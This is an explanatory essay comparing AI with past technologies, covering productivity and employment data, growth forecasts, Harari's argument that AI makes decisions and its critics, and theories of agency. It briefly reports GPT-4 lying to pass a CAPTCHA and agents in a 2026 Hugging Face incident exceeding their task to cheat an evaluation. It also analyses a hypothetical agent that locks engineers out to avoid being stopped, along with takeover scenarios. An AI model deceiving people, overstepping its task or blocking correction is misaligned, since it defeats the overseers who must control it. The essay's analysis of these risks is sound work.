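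Hours saved and horsepower supplied are different measures, so the comparison is inconclusive. It does suggest that AI has spread into actual work faster than the electric motor did, in under four years rather than two decades. The difference appears much smaller, though, than the number of people who have tried a chatbot would imply. Use is also very uneven, with the 9 percent who save the most time accounting for more than half of the hours saved.

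### What has changed in output, profits and jobs

If workers had spent every hour AI saved them on extra work, output per worker would have risen by about 2.5 percent since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, or nearly 0.7 percentage points a year. That yearly gain would already be more than steam contributed at its height.

The true figure is probably lower. Workers may spend the time they save on longer breaks or on checking what the AI wrote. They also judge their own speed badly. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. Models have improved greatly since then, but people are probably no better at estimating how long their work would have taken without AI.

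Official productivity statistics vary too much to show which of these possibilities is right. American productivity growth often swings by more than a percentage point from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, and swings of that size would easily hide a half-point contribution from AI. The normal-looking figures that Thompson cited in May are therefore consistent with either possibility.

Company accounts show equally little effect from AI. In the consultancy McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 percent of companies reported some effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. This is a generous measure, since even a tiny effect counts. But AI can bring real gains without raising profits. If every accountancy firm halves its costs and competition forces them all to halve their fees, customers gain but the firms' profits may not rise.

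Employees' accounts of their own workplaces help to explain these results. In May, 65 percent of employees in organisations that had introduced AI told Gallup that it had made them more productive, but only 14 percent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but that most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort. Most offices seem to have added AI without reorganising work around it, like the factory owner who replaced his steam engine with one big motor but kept the shafts and belts.

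Studies have so far found that AI has had little overall effect on employment, with a worrying exception among young workers. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. It found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of these occupations up to 2024, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 percent. But *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed ones.

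The two results are compatible. Employers who need fewer junior staff usually stop hiring before they cut pay, so a study of people who already have jobs could miss the change. But rising interest rates and a slump in hiring after the pandemic also hurt young programmers, and the American study could only partly account for this. Both studies describe AI much weaker than today's, so neither is a good guide to what happens next.

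### Small gains or explosive growth

Economists' predictions about AI and growth range from almost nothing to the fastest growth in history. Small differences in annual growth become very large in the end:

| Growth each year | Time for output to double | Output after 25 years (now = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.6 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 11 |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 95 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 706 |

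Rich countries' economies have grown at around 2 percent a year for a long time. Amodei suggests that AI may make sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year possible.

Daron Acemoglu, who won the 2024 Nobel prize for economics, made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of work that AI would affect by the savings on that work. He estimated that AI could help with about 20 percent of tasks and that using it would be profitable for about 23 percent of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks. If AI cuts the cost of those tasks by about 14.4 percent, productivity rises by roughly 0.7 percent over the whole decade.

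Acemoglu's method is sound for modest changes, but its inputs came from studies of chatbots in 2023 and earlier. If AI could profitably do half of all tasks at half the cost, the same calculation would give a gain of 25 percent over ten years, or more than 2 percentage points a year. Acemoglu also left out any gains from new science. The progress METR has measured since then makes the old inputs hard to defend today.

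The high predictions rest on a different mechanism, in which AI does all work, including research. Today, when a country adds machines faster than workers, each extra machine has fewer people to run it and adds less output. AI that could do all the work would remove that limit. Suppose $100 buys enough chips, robots and power to produce $30 of goods a year after paying for repairs. An economy that invested all $30 in more of the same would grow by 30 percent a year without extra workers. AI systems doing research would also look for ways to make the next $100 produce more, so growth could keep accelerating.

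Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu examined this argument and nine objections to it in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They concluded that growth about ten times faster than today's was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be very confident of it.

AI research is the part of this loop with the most direct evidence. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speedup. The *AI 2027* forecasters found that this was about five months ahead of their scenario. They all now expect that in 2027 AI will be able to replace a company's entire research staff, unless someone deliberately slows things down, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026),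 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR's estimate is very uncertain and covers only one company. Even if it is right, faster AI research doesn't necessarily speed up other work, such as building houses.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones raise the bottleneck objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They argue that whatever is essential and hard to improve may limit growth, however good people get at everything else. Suppose a country spends half its effort on things AI makes almost free, such as software and paperwork, and half on things AI can't speed up. Moving everyone to the second kind of work would at most double output. In farming, for example, machines multiplied what each worker could grow, but people wanted only so much food, so farming shrank as a share of the economy and its progress mattered less and less to overall growth.

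This objection is strong against the claim that AI confined to computers would produce 30 percent growth for decades. It is weaker against a short burst, and even a single doubling of output in ten years would mean growth of 7 percent a year, which no rich country at the technological frontier has ever sustained. The objection could also weaken over time, because robots could remove many of the remaining bottlenecks. The main question is how much work AI will be unable to do, and for how long, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with *AI 2027* about strong AGI.

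### Why work might not recover this time

Amodei doesn't think the amount of work is fixed, and he accepts that people have always recovered from earlier machines. If machines do 90 percent of a job, he points out, a worker can concentrate on the other 10 percent and produce ten times as much. That keeps everyone employed only if customers want ten times as much. They didn't want ten times as much food, so most Americans left farming, but they could move to factories and later to offices.

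He would "bet pretty strongly" against AI following the same course, for four reasons. The first two matter most.

- AI is improving faster than people can retrain. In two years it went from barely completing a line of code to writing nearly all the code of some engineers.
- It affects a very wide range of mental work at once. A graduate who can't find a job in finance could once have tried consulting or law, which need similar abilities. AI may be good at all three, and also at whatever new jobs appear.
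- It seems to be climbing from weaker workers to stronger ones in every field, so it may displace people with less intellectual ability, who can't fix that by retraining.
- Companies quickly repair its weaknesses. Image models used to draw hands with the wrong number of fingers, and people who thought this would last were soon wrong.

The usual reply to the point about speed is that employers adopt technology slowly. Amodei agrees that this would delay any job losses, which is why he gave a range of one to five years when he predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs. But he thinks start-ups with few employees will overtake the slow firms. The survey evidence supports the economists so far, and in January even Amodei thought AI was probably not displacing jobs yet.

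His point about weaknesses holds best for those that are easy to see. Anyone can count fingers, but METR's staff had to read the AI's proposed tests and judge whether they were useful. Collecting thousands of such judgements to train a model would cost a company much more. Jobs that are mostly about deciding what is worth doing may therefore last longer than his account suggests, though probably not for ever, given how much closer models came to METR's standard in a year.

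Some economists rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Suppose an hour on a chip can do bookkeeping worth $100 or drug research worth $1,000. If chips are scarce, their owners will use them for research, and a human bookkeeper will keep her job even though the chip is better at it. But if companies build so many chips that an hour costs 50 cents, nobody will pay her much more than 50 cents for the same work. Amodei adds that when AI is thousands of times more productive, even the trouble of dealing with a person could outweigh the gain. People could still have something to trade, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee them a wage they can live on.

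Other replies are that people will move into physical work or jobs where customers want a human. Amodei expects AI to speed up robotics, and notes that his sister preferred Claude's bedside manner to her carers' during a difficult pregnancy. One patient's experience is weak evidence about nurses' jobs. His better argument is that these occupations would have to absorb nearly everyone.

### How reversible the change is

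Most workplaces could still give up AI fairly easily. They would lose some time, but they have added it to their old way of working without rebuilding around it. This will change if they stop training junior staff, since a firm that hires no beginners for ten years will have few experts who can work without AI. Once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies.

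Amodei worries most about a loss of bargaining power. Nineteenth-century factory workers could strike because their employers needed them, and that helped them win better laws. He thinks democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing ordinary people. If the economy stopped needing them while wealth gathered in a few hands, those who had lost out would find it much harder to change the rules. Employment figures don't show this happening yet, but the risk would be a reason to act before they do.

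### Ten times bigger and ten times faster

In August 2025 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, told the Guardian that AI would be ten times bigger than the industrial revolution and maybe ten times faster. Output per worker in Britain rose by 64 percent in the 90 years from 1770 to 1860. A rise ten times as large in a tenth of the time would be 640 percent in nine years, or growth of about 25 percent a year.

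Nothing in the economic record of 2026 resembles that. As a prediction, the slogan means explosive growth. That would require AI that can do nearly all work, and anyone defending the prediction would also have to answer the bottleneck objection. AI's abilities are certainly growing faster than the steam engine's ever did, but growth in abilities is not the same as growth in economic output.

The slogan's claims about size and speed should also be considered separately. Ten times the speed without ten times the size would mean growth of 64 percent in nine years, or under 6 percent a year. China grew faster than that for decades, mostly by adopting methods already invented elsewhere, so the pace is possible for a whole society. It could still be brutal for particular workers. Handloom weavers lost nearly three quarters of their pay in the 25 years after 1805. At ten times the speed, they would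 have lost it in two and a half years, less time than an apprenticeship in another trade took.

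## Whether AI is the first technology that makes decisions

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI is the first technology that makes decisions, in his book *Nexus* (2024) and in a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He thinks it is a mistake to see AI as just a bigger, faster version of steam or electricity, a view that even someone who accepts the most dramatic forecasts could hold. If he is right, the history of earlier machines may be a poor guide to AI.

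### Harari's argument

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Every earlier invention left the decisions about its use to people.
2. AI can make decisions and create new ideas by itself.
3. So AI differs in kind from earlier inventions. It is an agent, and they were tools.
4. Agents can take power from the people who employ them, so AI can take power from humanity.

A tool does what its user chooses, while an agent selects its own actions in pursuit of a goal. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, Harari told the magazine editor Nathan Gardels that people decide what to print with a printing press and which cities to destroy with an atom bomb, but that AI can start making such choices itself. In Davos he used the example of a knife, according to the transcript in *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (Digital Watch, 2026). A knife's owner decides whether to chop salad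 or kill someone with it, but Harari describes AI as a knife that makes this decision itself and can also invent new kinds of knife.

He also emphasizes AI's ability to create new ideas. In a guest post for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, he writes that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but couldn't write a new commentary on it. He now insists that AI is an agent and not a tool, but Fortune (2023) reported that he earlier called it a tool, though the first one able to make decisions by itself.

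His evidence includes banks that use AI to judge loan applications, but his favourite example is social media. Companies gave their algorithms the goal of keeping people on the site longer. The algorithms learned to do this by spreading hatred and fear, although nobody had told them to. A review of *Nexus* in the Australian Book Review mentions two more of his examples: the program that beat the world champion at the board game Go with a strategy nobody had used before, and OpenAI's GPT-4, which lied to get past a test that websites use to keep out robots.

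Harari describes two ways AI could take power, one of which is rebellion. In a story he admits is partly myth, Vortigern, a king of the Britons, hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won, saw that the country was rich and its people weak, and took it for themselves. Harari thinks leaders who want AI to fight their wars overlook that it could do the same.

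In Harari's view, AI could also gain power more quietly, inside banks, armies and ministries, without building robots. He told Gardels that a brilliant tax lawyer would be helpless on the savannah but is more powerful than any lion inside the American legal system, because she knows how to use it. AI might invent financial products too complex for anyone to understand or regulate. Horses can see people trade them for gold coins but can't grasp what money is, and Harari fears that people could end up in the same position.

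### Three things "decide" can mean

Whether this argument works depends on what counts as a decision. The word covers at least three levels:

- Following a fixed rule, where a device responds to some condition in the way its makers specified.
- Making a learned choice, where a system picks among options by criteria it has learned from data or practice, in pursuit of a goal that people gave it.
- Setting goals, where a system chooses for itself what to aim at.

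| Example | What it does | Level | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Turns on the heating below 19°C | Fixed rule | The temperature |
| Landmine | Explodes under enough weight | Fixed rule | Where to lay it |
| Credit-scoring model | Estimates from past loans whether an applicant will repay | Learned choice | The goal, the data and the cut-off |
| Coding agent | Plans, writes and tests a program | Learned choice, with a huge range of options | The job, and what the agent can access |

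The credit model shows how people and machines can share a decision. Suppose a bank earns £100 on a loan that the customer repays and loses £600 on one that she doesn't. It makes money on average only if the chance of default is below one in seven, or about 14 percent. If the model puts an applicant's chance at 11 percent, the bank expects to make 0.89 × £100 − 0.11 × £600 = £23, so it lends. People chose to aim for profit, and the cut-off follows from that. But the model calculated how much a recent change of address should count against her from thousands of old loans, without anyone at the bank deciding it.

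If following a fixed rule counts as deciding, Harari's claim that earlier inventions left decisions to people is false. A soldier who lays a landmine chooses the field, but not whether the mine kills an enemy, a farmer or a child. It may kill someone decades after the war, when his army no longer exists. Harari could fairly reply that the soldier decided to kill whoever stepped there, but by that reasoning the bank decided to lend to everyone whose estimated risk was below 14 percent, and the credit model decided nothing.

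The landmine also shows that the level of a decision is a poor guide to its importance, since a very crude device can kill and a sophisticated learned system may only recommend songs.

If deciding means setting goals, Harari is right about earlier inventions, since no printing press or bomb chose its own purpose. But it is much harder to show that AI chooses its own. Social media companies set the goal of keeping people online, and their algorithms found ways to achieve it. Harari said in Davos that AI agents have recently proved able to acquire a will to survive. Resistance to being switched off wouldn't prove this, because an agent can't finish any task once it is off, so it might protect itself only to achieve the goal people gave it.

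Both premises come closest to being true for learned choice. AI plainly makes such choices, unlike presses, bombs and steam engines. Lenders were using statistical scores well before the current wave of AI, which casts doubt on whether AI is the first technology to do so, but Harari could count those systems as early AI, as he already does with the algorithms behind social media feeds. He then risks making his claim true by definition. He told Gardels that if people can anticipate everything a system will do, it isn't AI. Under that definition, AI will always be unpredictable, but many products that companies sell as AI won't qualify.

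Learned choice still isn't enough to support his conclusion about power. A credit model can take thousands of decisions away from loan officers, but it can't take over the bank, because it can only score applicants. A coding agent, by contrast, can write almost any program and run it. His conclusion therefore requires a system that learns to choose from a wide range of options and can act on its choices. It doesn't require AI to have goals of its own. The mercenaries are a misleading example because they did have their own goals. The lawyer is a better one because she can cause a great deal of trouble while faithfully pursuing what her client asked for.

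### Whether "agent" hides the people responsible

In *AI is not an agent*, an article for the Oxford Internet Institute, Anoush Margaryan (2025) quotes a version of Harari's claim and calls it erroneous. She says people tend to describe AI as a competitor, a collaborator or a tool, and that only "tool" is right. In her view, an agent acts with forethought and intention, adjusts its own conduct and reflects on it, and current machines can't do these things. She thinks "collaborator" is as bad as "competitor", because real collaboration requires partners with a similar capacity for intention and responsibility.

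She also makes the serious political objection that talk of powerful machines moves agency from people in general to whoever designs and controls the machines, though it seems to move it to the machines themselves. A bank that tells a customer "the algorithm turned you down" may be accurate, but it leaves out the managers who chose the data, set the cut-off and decided that nobody would check the result. Institutions can make this excuse without AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple income averaging to demand money from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing, and the Australian Book Review's critic blames the politicians who handed compassion and care over to an algorithm.

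But people can be responsible for what an agent does. A haulage company is responsible for its drivers' mistakes at work, even though drivers are fully agents. Calling AI an agent therefore needn't excuse anyone. Some companies would like it to excuse them, but that isn't evidence that AI is a tool.

Margaryan's view is partly a recommendation that AI should remain firmly under human control and serve human purposes. Harari would presumably like that too, but recommending human control doesn't show that humans have it.

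Margaryan cites the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider, who in 1960 imagined a partnership in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while computers did the routine work. Computers now do some of the work he assigned to people. A coding agent that finds a bug forms a hypothesis about the cause, tests it and judges whether the repair worked, though people still set the goal and usually the criteria. Margaryan notes that even Licklider admitted people might end up serving the machines more than being served by them.

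### Print, markets and bureaucracies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues object for a different reason in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025). They think the debate about whether large models are intelligent agents rests on a misconception. Large models, including the language models behind chatbots, combine two older kinds of technology.

Cultural technologies, such as writing, print and internet search, give people access to what other people know. A job applicant who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter draws on thousands of earlier applicants whose letters the model learned from, and on the workers who rated its answers. Social technologies, such as markets, bureaucracies and elections, condense more information than anyone could handle into something people can act on. For example, a baker who knows the current price of flour doesn't need to know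 about the drought that ruined the wheat.

Farrell and colleagues say that intelligent agents perceive a changing world, build models of it, revise them as evidence comes in and design new goals. They think large models only generate text and pictures from statistical patterns and have no conception of truth. People mistake these models for agents, they argue, because humans have always used imaginary characters, from Hercules to Peter Rabbit, to pass on information. They still think AI could have effects comparable to those of print, markets and bureaucracies, which helped to transform the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, though these effects would differ from those of steam or electricity.

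The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi extend the idea in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call it a category error to see large models as "self-motivated agents in the making". They prefer to ask what each social technology leaves out when it simplifies the world, and who gains from that.

Farrell and Shalizi give the example of the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted wheat into grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Suppose the top grade allowed 2 percent dirt. A farmer whose wheat had 3 percent would get a lower price, but the owner of the grain elevator could mix it with an equal amount of wheat that had 1 percent and sell it all as top grade. The farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how. Farrell and Shalizi expect people to have similar trouble explaining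 what AI systems are doing to them, since nobody knows exactly what the models leave out.

### Whether markets and bureaucracies already decide

This comparison casts doubt on Harari's first premise. When the wheat harvest fails, farmers charge more, bakers raise their prices and a poor family buys less bread. The market determines who goes without, but no farmer or baker chose that family. An official who refuses a visa is applying rules written by other people, who had never heard of the applicant. *Understanding AI as a social technology* quotes the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who described organisations, like markets, as "vast distributed computers". It also quotes Shalizi, who wrote in 2010 that markets and bureaucracies have a "drive" to expand. He avoided the word "purpose" because it sounded too human.

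AI isn't the first technology to make decisions if markets and bureaucracies are human inventions that determine who gets food, loans and visas without any one person deciding. Harari answered part of this objection in Davos. He said that the law treats a corporation as a person, but when Alphabet buys another company, human executives or shareholders make the decision. AI could soon manage a bank account, file a lawsuit or run a company without them.

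That answer works for takeovers but not for the price of bread, which no executive sets for the whole market. A better answer is that every step in a market or a bureaucracy needs a person, whereas an AI agent can carry out the steps itself. Shoppers can go elsewhere, clerks can bend a rule, soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can leak documents to a newspaper. Farrell and colleagues concede something close to this when they say that cultural and social technologies would achieve nothing without the abilities of individual people.

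Farrell and Shalizi note that when an official meets a case the rules don't cover, she can use it to rethink what the policy is for. That may be lost if an algorithm decides instead, because it applies the boundary it has already learned, sometimes with misplaced confidence. They also argue that officials constantly have to trade off aims that can't be measured on the same scale, such as stimulating the economy and giving unemployed people immediate help. Engineers can't train a system to find the best answer when nobody can say how to score one. Farrell and Shalizi conclude that AI can't replace bureaucracy in the way enthusiasts promise. But a minister could still put AI in charge of such decisions, and it would then be making them, even if badly.

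Even if AI is only a social technology, like bureaucracy, it could do enormous harm. Farrell and Shalizi recount that in Maoist China, official figures exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. The system was made entirely of people, and we can explain the famine without treating the statistics as an agent.

### What agents have changed

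In March 2025, Farrell and colleagues accepted that an artificial system could in principle become an intelligent agent, since human brains do, but they thought every existing system was far from doing so. At the time, AI could handle programming tasks that took a person about an hour. The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

A coding agent usually works in a loop:

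1. A person describes the job and gives the agent access to some files and programs.
2. A language model writes a plan and a first command.
3. Ordinary software runs the command and returns the result to the model.
4. The model reads the result, revises its plan if necessary and writes the next command.
5. The loop continues until the model judges that the job is done, or someone stops it.

The model itself still only produces text. But when software runs that text as commands, the whole system perceives part of the world, acts on it and changes its approach when something fails. Those are most of the abilities that Farrell and colleagues say make something an agent. The system also sets itself smaller goals, such as finding a missing password, although a person assigned the overall job.

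In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, agents went much further than anyone intended to cheat on an evaluation. People can describe that as an extreme case of learned choice, since someone had set the evaluation. But according to Amodei, the agents also went after targets unrelated to their task, which looks a little more like setting goals. They may instead have wrongly judged that those targets would help, and one incident isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

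Farrell and colleagues wrote that language models are no more agents than card catalogues were. That comparison has also become harder to defend, because AI has now proved a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove since the 1970s. The proof supports Harari's claim about new ideas, but it doesn't show that the model wanted to prove anything.

A narrower form of the social view still holds. An agent draws nearly everything it knows from what people have written, and it works inside companies and governments whose rules affect what it does. Farrell and colleagues are right that both facts deserve study, but they are no longer a reason to deny that the agent selects its own actions.

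### Philosophers on each side

Part of this disagreement is about what words mean. Facal (2026) explains in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that AI researchers often call a system an agent without implying that it has experiences or moral responsibility, whereas philosophers usually mean something more demanding. The philosopher Fabio Tollon discusses two senses of "autonomy" as well. Engineers call a system autonomous if it can operate without much human control, while in moral philosophy autonomy is part of what makes someone responsible. A robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous only in the engineers' sense.

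Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, treats agency as something a system can have in different respects and to different degrees. He scores it on five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness, which a system has if supposing that it has goals helps people to predict what it does. A chess program passes this test and a pocket calculator fails it.
- Autonomy, or the ability to start acting without a prompt and to learn from experience.
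- Efficacy, or the ability to affect the world without someone else's help.
- Planning, or making decisions that depend on one another over a long period.
- Intentionality, or acting for reasons that the system can examine and then accept or reject.

A thermostat is arguably slightly goal-directed, because it keeps the room at 19°C even when somebody opens a window, but it doesn't plan. A coding agent is clearly goal-directed and plans well, but it is less autonomous, since it normally waits for someone to give it a job. Dung thought language models had no efficacy because they only produced text, but he made an exception for models augmented in some way, which includes coding agents. He also reserved high efficacy for systems that act on the physical world, which seems too strict because banks and hospitals run on computers.

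Whether a coding agent acts for reasons is much less clear. It can write out the reasons for a plan, criticise them and choose a different plan, but nobody can be sure that the written reasons drive its behaviour. Two other papers use a less demanding standard for agency. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) counts a system as an agent to the extent that it adapts its actions as if it had beliefs and goals. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) points to Smallville, a simulated town whose characters use a language model to observe events, reflect on them and make plans. People explain one another's behaviour in similar terms. But the researchers who built Smallville gave each character its goals in a written backstory, so even these agents didn't start with their own goals.

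The computer scientist Joseph Keshet (2026) takes the other side, arguing in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that only a being that can commit itself to an action, and recognise the action as its own, can be morally responsible. He argues that this requires thoughts that mean something to the thinker, and he thinks language models, like thermometers, have none. A person who wrongly believes there is a dog in the garden has made a mistake, but a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only broken, because its reading means something only to the people who look at it.

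Keshet adds that randomness in a model's output doesn't amount to choice. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and software usually picks one partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. He argues that this makes the model less predictable but not the author of what it produces. He applies this even to models that write out their reasoning, because in his view they select among possible answers without endorsing any of them.

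One of his supporting points is out of date. He says developers train these models only to predict the next word in text that people wrote, and the models never learn from their own attempts. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts. This training may not give a model thoughts that mean anything to it, but it does teach the model to reach goals as well as to imitate sentences.

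Keshet could still be right that responsibility stays with designers, users and institutions, a conclusion Margaryan would welcome. But that wouldn't resolve Harari's concern. Keshet's own example of someone who isn't to blame is a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. If that person is driving, the car is still out of control. Similarly, a system could take power from people without understanding what it was doing or deserving blame for it.

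*Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* proposes that an agent is something that things can be "up to", and doubts that language models qualify. This account also fits the three levels rather well. Nothing is up to a landmine, while a coding agent has, in an ordinary sense, some things up to it, such as which file to edit first, but not what the job is. If "up to" means that the agent could be praised or blamed for the edit, Keshet's objection applies again, but if it means only that nobody else picks the file, today's agents meet the definition.

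### What a difference in kind would require

A new technology differs in kind from earlier ones only if they are an unreliable guide to it, so being the first to do something isn't enough. Radio was the first technology to carry a voice across an ocean without a wire, but lawmakers could still use what they had learned from printing to deal with libel. Anyone who defends Harari's claim that AI is different in kind has to name a lesson from history that no longer holds because AI makes decisions.

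The lesson from past technological revolutions that is most likely to fail for AI is that people can eventually correct their mistakes. Parliament took decades to restrict child labour in factories, and many owners fought it, but the machines couldn't obstruct the law. An AI agent with enough options might prevent people from correcting it. Suppose an agent ranks its plans only by the chance of finishing its task. One plan leaves engineers able to stop it and has a 90 percent chance of success, while another locks them out and has a 99 percent chance. The agent will choose the second plan, even though it has no will to survive, no goals of its own and no feelings about engineers. A credit model could never do this, however accurate its predictions, because locking people out isn't one of its options.

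Developers can train agents to reject such plans, and can also deny the agents the access needed to carry them out. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will fail with a very capable system, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it can work. Harari's argument doesn't settle who is right, but it does show why they are arguing about something nobody had to consider with power looms.

Learned choice can therefore make AI different in kind from earlier technologies, but only when a system also has many options, the access to act on them and little supervision. Coding agents already have this combination inside some computer systems. Elsewhere, people mostly still decide whether to grant it, as Vortigern decided to invite his mercenaries. Harari ended his Davos speech by asking leaders whether their countries would recognise AI systems as legal persons, able to own property and go to court, and the question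 makes sense only if they can still refuse.

Other lessons from history may still apply. Hospitals, for example, will need time to reorganise around AI whether it is a tool or an agent.

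## Which decisions earlier machines took from people, and which AI is taking

Printing, factories and telephones all changed who made certain decisions, and machines took over a few of them, although Harari says that every earlier invention left the decisions to people. We can compare those changes with what AI does now by asking who made each decision before, who or what made it afterwards, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether people were still needed to carry it out. The most worrying argument about handing decisions to AI depends on the answer to the last question.

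### Decisions that passed to other people

Before Gutenberg, a book survived in Europe only if people kept copying it by hand, and monks, university booksellers and their customers chose what to copy one volume at a time. A printer paid for paper and labour before he sold any copies, so he had to guess what hundreds of strangers would buy. Authors also lost some control. After Luther circulated his theses in 1517, printers in Leipzig, Nuremberg and Basel reprinted them, and he complained that he had never meant them to travel so far.

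Rulers and bishops then tried to take back the decision about what could be printed. In 1557 the English crown gave the Stationers' Company, a London guild, control over most of the country's printing, and two years later the pope issued an index of forbidden books. England's licensing system lasted until 1695, when Parliament let the law lapse. At every stage people made the decision, and other people could challenge it.

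The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor moved decisions from machinists to planners with very little new machinery. In the 1880s, a machinist decided how fast to run his lathe and how deep to cut, and his foreman often knew less about it than he did. Taylor and his colleagues spent more than twenty years on cutting experiments and turned the results into slide rules that a clerk could use. In *Shop Management* (1903), Taylor wrote that "all possible brain work should be removed from the shop" and handed to a planning department, which would send each worker written instructions.

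Harry Braverman, a former metalworker, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that employers everywhere were separating the planning of work from the doing of it, and that machines helped them enforce this. One of his examples was the machine tool controlled by a programmer's tape instead of a machinist's hands. His critics thought he underestimated both the new skilled jobs and workers' resistance. The history of Frederick Taylor's time studies partly supports them. In 1911 an officer's assistant timed a moulder with a stopwatch at the Watertown Arsenal, an army factory in Massachusetts, and the moulders walked out. From 1915 Congress banned such timing in government arsenals. Managers elsewhere kept much of the control over the work that Taylor's method had given them, but workers could bargain over it because production still depended on them.

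### Decisions built into machinery

A steam engine's attendant once had to watch its speed and turn a valve to keep it steady. James Watt's governor of 1788 did this automatically. The engine turned a spindle from which two heavy balls hung. When the engine sped up, the balls swung outwards and levers partly closed the steam valve. When it slowed, the balls dropped and the valve opened again. An engineer chose the speed, but no one had to decide when or how far to turn the valve.

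The Jacquard loom of 1804 replaced workers but took over hardly any decisions. On older looms for patterned silk, an assistant pulled cords to lift the right threads for each row. Jacquard's loom used a chain of punched cards instead, one for each row, and a hook lifted a thread only where the card had a hole. The cards replaced the assistant, who had been following a pattern that somebody else designed.

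Telephone operators had more discretion. An operator could put an urgent call first, tell a caller that the doctor was out, or listen in. According to a popular story, Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented his automatic switch because an operator was sending his customers to a rival. In his system, which he patented in 1891, the caller's signals moved the switch step by step to the right line. Callers gained control over where their calls went, but nobody took over the operator's judgement about which calls were urgent.

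| Decision | Before | Afterwards | Could people reverse it? | Did it still take people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which texts to copy | Copyists and customers | Printers, licensers and readers | Partly, by banning or reprinting | Yes |
| How fast to cut metal | Machinists | Managers | Yes, through strikes and laws | Yes |
| How far to open a steam valve | Attendants | A governor that engineers set | Yes, at once | Only for setting and repairs |
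| Which threads to lift | Designers, through assistants | Designers, through cards | Yes, by changing the cards | Yes, to work the loom |
| Which telephone line to connect | Callers and operators | Callers, through a switch | Yes, at some expense | Only for repairs and unusual calls |

### Why faster machines needed more managers

Machines also created new kinds of decisions, as the sociologist James Beniger explains in *The Control Revolution* (1986). While goods moved no faster than a horse or a sailing ship, a merchant could keep track of his business with letters and a few clerks. Steam power moved goods and people too quickly for that. In October 1841, two passenger trains on the Western Railroad in Massachusetts collided head-on, killing two people. The company responded with strict timetables, written rules and a hierarchy of managers.

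Beniger calls this kind of failure a crisis of control. He thinks the telegraph, the large office, the standard form and the punched-card tabulator were responses to it. Somebody had to decide which train should wait, how many wagons to send and how much flour to order, so companies hired large numbers of clerks and managers.

Most of the important decisions that earlier machines moved or created went to other people. The five cases in the table are too few to prove this for every machine, and the governor and the telephone switch are exceptions. But both followed a fixed rule with a few possible responses, which an engineer could work out in advance, so neither could have run the railway's timetable. AI could do both the attendant's work and the clerks', so a new crisis of control might not create jobs for people.

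### What people ask chatbots to decide

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of what people hand over to AI in conversation, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models graded the conversations. They looked for three dangers: that a user would come to believe something false, adopt a moral judgement that wasn't really her own, or act against her own values because she had left the decision to Claude.

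Letting Claude do something didn't count as harm in itself. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because she has satellite navigation still gets where she wants to go. The third danger was severe only if a user left Claude many decisions in different parts of her life.

At that level, each danger appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1 percent of those about software. Some users asked the AI to write complete messages to a partner, sent them word for word and came back for more.

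In 0.018 percent of conversations, there were signs that this had actually led someone to act against their values. Some users regretted a message at once and wrote things like "it wasn't me". At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 18,000 such cases daily. The true rate could be higher, because the study could detect regret only if the user mentioned it in the same conversation. The rates of severe danger are also rough. The AI grader came within one level of a human grader in more than 95 percent of cases, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

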